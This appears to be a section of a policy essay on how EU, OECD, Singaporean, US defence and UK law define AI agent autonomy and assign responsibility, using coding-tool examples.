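Lawmakers have to decide who should answer for an agent, because no measurement of the agent can settle that. They first need to say which systems a rule covers, and several official texts use the word "autonomy" to do so. The amount of autonomy they require depends on the rule's purpose. The EU's AI Act requires very little, because its definition determines which systems the Act covers, and a chatbot is autonomous enough to qualify. The US Defense Department requires much more, because it wants to single out the few weapons that need special review. It does not count a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by its operator as an autonomous weapon.

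### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. Taken literally, "varying levels" sets no minimum, since zero could be a level. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supplies a minimum with the phrase "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

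The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a very low minimum for autonomy, excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs someone to type in its input qualifies if it produces an output that nobody has "explicitly and exactly specified". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

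The chat assistant passes this test because the programmer doesn't specify the corrected code. The standing agent passes too, and so does an email spam filter, which the Commission gives as an example of an AI system.

The autonomy requirement excludes few systems, so whether something counts as an AI system depends mostly on the condition about inference. A thermostat that turns on the heater while everyone is asleep surely has some independence from human involvement, but it isn't an AI system because it only follows a rule that people wrote, and recital 12 excludes such systems. This example suggests that a system can have some autonomy without inferring anything, although the European Commission says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand". The Act also doesn't require anything like Sifakis's self-adaptation, since it says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment.

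### What the label changes in Europe

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A system is high-risk, regardless of how autonomous it is, if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as access to education. A chatbot that ranks college applicants could be high-risk even if a person checks every ranking, while the standing agent that rewrites a shop's checkout overnight might not be.

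The intended purpose of a general-purpose agent is hard to determine. In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the Commission proposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the instructions suggest that such uses are feasible. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system, so a provider can't avoid the duties by dividing the work among them.

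These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, but did not change the wording on autonomy. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date from which the amending law applies.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. Since August 2026, agents that interact with people or generate content have had to meet transparency rules. A model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing "systemic risk", which gives its provider further duties to manage risk.

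That designation comes closer to setting a high bar, but it applies to the model, and the four coding tools show that a model alone determines little about a tool's autonomy. A voluntary code of practice partly makes up for this. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers who follow it must also test their models inside larger systems with tools, including as agents that pursue a goal over time.

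Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duties for high-risk systems suit agents. One duty is to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes that each output is either right or wrong. They describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. It did badly, but it would be hard to say what percentage of its decisions were accurate. A vending machine is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that manages a hospital's waiting list would raise the same problem.

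Other laws apply whether or not a system is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. If the standing agent published customers' addresses, the shop could be breaching data protection law no matter how closely its programmers had supervised the agent.

### The OECD's definition and its work on agents

The AI Act's definition closely resembles that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated the work to it. The OECD's definition says that "different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy", which describes AI systems in general and doesn't set a condition that each one must meet. The EU moved similar words into the main clause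 of its definition, and the Commission treats them as a requirement.

Before 2023, the OECD's definition said that AI systems "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD changed the wording because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time, but the EU kept it. Some tools now fit that description rather well, since a user can quickly change Claude Code's autonomy by switching permission modes.

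The OECD also holds that an AI system's objectives always trace back to a human who began its development, although the system may develop sub-objectives. Such a system can still be autonomous by the OECD's definition, which considers only how much a system does without people. If autonomy instead meant setting one's own ends, one might conclude that no AI system is autonomous.

In February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a study of existing definitions. An OECD summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act "with a degree of autonomy". The summary generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. The standing agent would therefore be an AI agent but not agentic AI, unless it handed work to other agents.

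The trade publication PPC Land reports that the study distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the first level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts without human involvement. The study also separates autonomy from agency, which involves forming goals and reasoning about them. A thermostat has autonomy without agency because it can work independently but can't reason about its goals. Sifakis reaches the opposite verdict.

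### Singapore's two questions about an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that use agents. The framework notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but it distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

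The table applies the European and Singaporean definitions to two of the coding tools.

| | Chat assistant | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous enough for the AI Act? | Yes, because nobody specifies the code it writes | Yes, for the same reason |
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Probably not, if it only fixes a shop's software | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Action-space (Singapore) | None beyond its reply | Reads and changes files, runs tests |
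| Autonomy (Singapore) | Low: a person directs each step | High: it chooses bugs and steps, though people review its patches |

The European definition doesn't distinguish the two tools, while Singapore's separates them on both counts. IMDA might not even call the chat assistant an agent, since it says agents usually plan and act over several steps.

In January 2026, IMDA defined autonomy as the degree to which an agent could decide "when and how" to act, but the May version, updated in June, includes only "how". Under the January wording, an agent that starts work unprompted because it notices a fault would have counted as more autonomous for deciding when to act. IMDA doesn't list this among its main changes, so it may only have meant to simplify the wording.

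Under the guidance, an agent's degree of autonomy is one factor in assessing risk, alongside what it can do and whether people can reverse its actions. Nothing in the guidance depends on whether the agent counts as "autonomous". IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. The shop could let the standing agent edit code freely but require a person's consent before it deletes customer records.

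### Higher thresholds for weapons and cars

The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the full definition, which also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The department removed the word "human" before "operator" in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but this makes little difference because the policy still defines an operator as a person. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 revision of the policy as the most recent.

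The word "can" makes this definition depend on what a weapon is able to do. Under this definition, a weapon that can choose its own targets is autonomous even if an operator watches it constantly and is ready to override it. Ferreira would call the same weapon delegated if a commander keeps the authority to redirect it.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the department's categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A gun that fires at anything warm that crosses a line could count as autonomous, because no person picks the individual target. A missile that finds its own way around islands to a ship chosen by its operator is only semi-autonomous. Sifakis would probably rank the missile as more autonomous, since it has to plan while the gun follows one fixed rule.

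Classifying a weapon as autonomous triggers a review but doesn't ban it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that anyone in the Department of Defense who proposes an autonomous weapon must pass a rigorous review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Cyber weapons are exempt, so an LLM-driven agent that chose which enemy computers to attack wouldn't need this review. The department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have controls that help operators make informed decisions about targets.

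An article in Just Security argues that these definitions need an update. People also use the terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control". Some of these terms describe what a weapon can do and others describe military policy, but people often use them interchangeably.

If we treated bugs as targets, the department's definition would separate two tools that the AI Act puts in the same category. The standing agent would be autonomous because it selects the bug it fixes, while the task agent would be semi-autonomous because a person selects the bug for it. The distinction depends on whether the tool itself performs the function that Sifakis calls goal management.

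A high threshold can also shift responsibility. The think tank Interface, whose levels of agent autonomy are meant to help courts assign liability, draws lessons from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under that Act, a car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. While an authorised car drives itself, prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driver's seat for how it drives. This seems fair, because the law doesn't require that person to watch the road.

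By the same reasoning, a user who approves every command should answer for more of what an agent does than one who only sets its goal. The British authorities authorise a car to drive itself in particular places and conditions, and a company has to take responsibility for it. The comparison with an agent is imperfect because nobody authorises a general-purpose agent for each job a user might give it. A user who turns off all approvals and sends an agent to negotiate a lease may be relying on it for something its developer never tested.

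### A difference of degree or of kind?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to levels of autonomy. They argue that an agent's autonomy is a change of structure, from a single pass through a model to a loop that acts through other software, rather than "a slider". A single scale, they argue, makes an agent look like a chatbot with slightly less supervision. They point out that an older, smaller model has a great deal of agency if it runs in a loop and can change a database, while the most advanced model has none if it only writes text. They conclude that regulators should pay attention to permissions, isolation and the code around the model.

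If the chat assistant writes a command that would delete every customer's address, nothing happens until the programmer runs it, whereas the standing agent can run the command itself. Supervising the chat assistant less closely wouldn't let it run commands.

In some cases, what a system can affect matters more than whether it has an agent loop. A workflow with no agent loop could send a complaint through a model once and then automatically pay whatever refund the model suggests. An agent with read-only access to a library catalogue could repeat its loop 300 times and change nothing. Whether a system chooses its next step and whether it can affect anything are separate questions, and Singapore's framework handles them better because it includes both.

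Defenders of levels can also reply that a scale can have thresholds, just as water freezes at a particular temperature. Zheng and colleagues mark one on their permission scale, where an agent's failures are bad advice up to level 2 and unwanted actions from level 3. The OECD's four levels have a similar line between recommending an action and carrying it out. Degrees still matter above the line, because an agent that needs approval for each command is easier to stop than one that needs none. A law could impose some duties on any system that acts and add others as human approval disappears.

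Osmond and Jego rely on degrees themselves, since the definition they propose requires "minimal human intervention". They also complain that regulators who reserve "agentic" for levels 4 and 5 would leave risky level 3 agents unregulated. That is an objection to where the threshold is, and lawmakers could meet it by lowering the threshold.

The reply shows that a scale can distinguish the chatbot from the agent, but the AI Act's definition doesn't, because its only threshold is so low that both are above it. The European Commission calls the level of autonomy an important consideration when providers design human oversight, but its guidelines on the definition don't specify the level at which any particular duty begins.

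Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act's division between providers, who develop systems, and deployers, who use them, breaks down when a deployer puts someone else's model in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Digital Omnibus addresses part of this problem. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk now counts as its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. But the rule applies only if the purpose changes. If the shop turned its chat assistant into a standing agent, the purpose would still be to fix bugs, so the rule wouldn't apply, even though the tool could now change the shop's software by itself.
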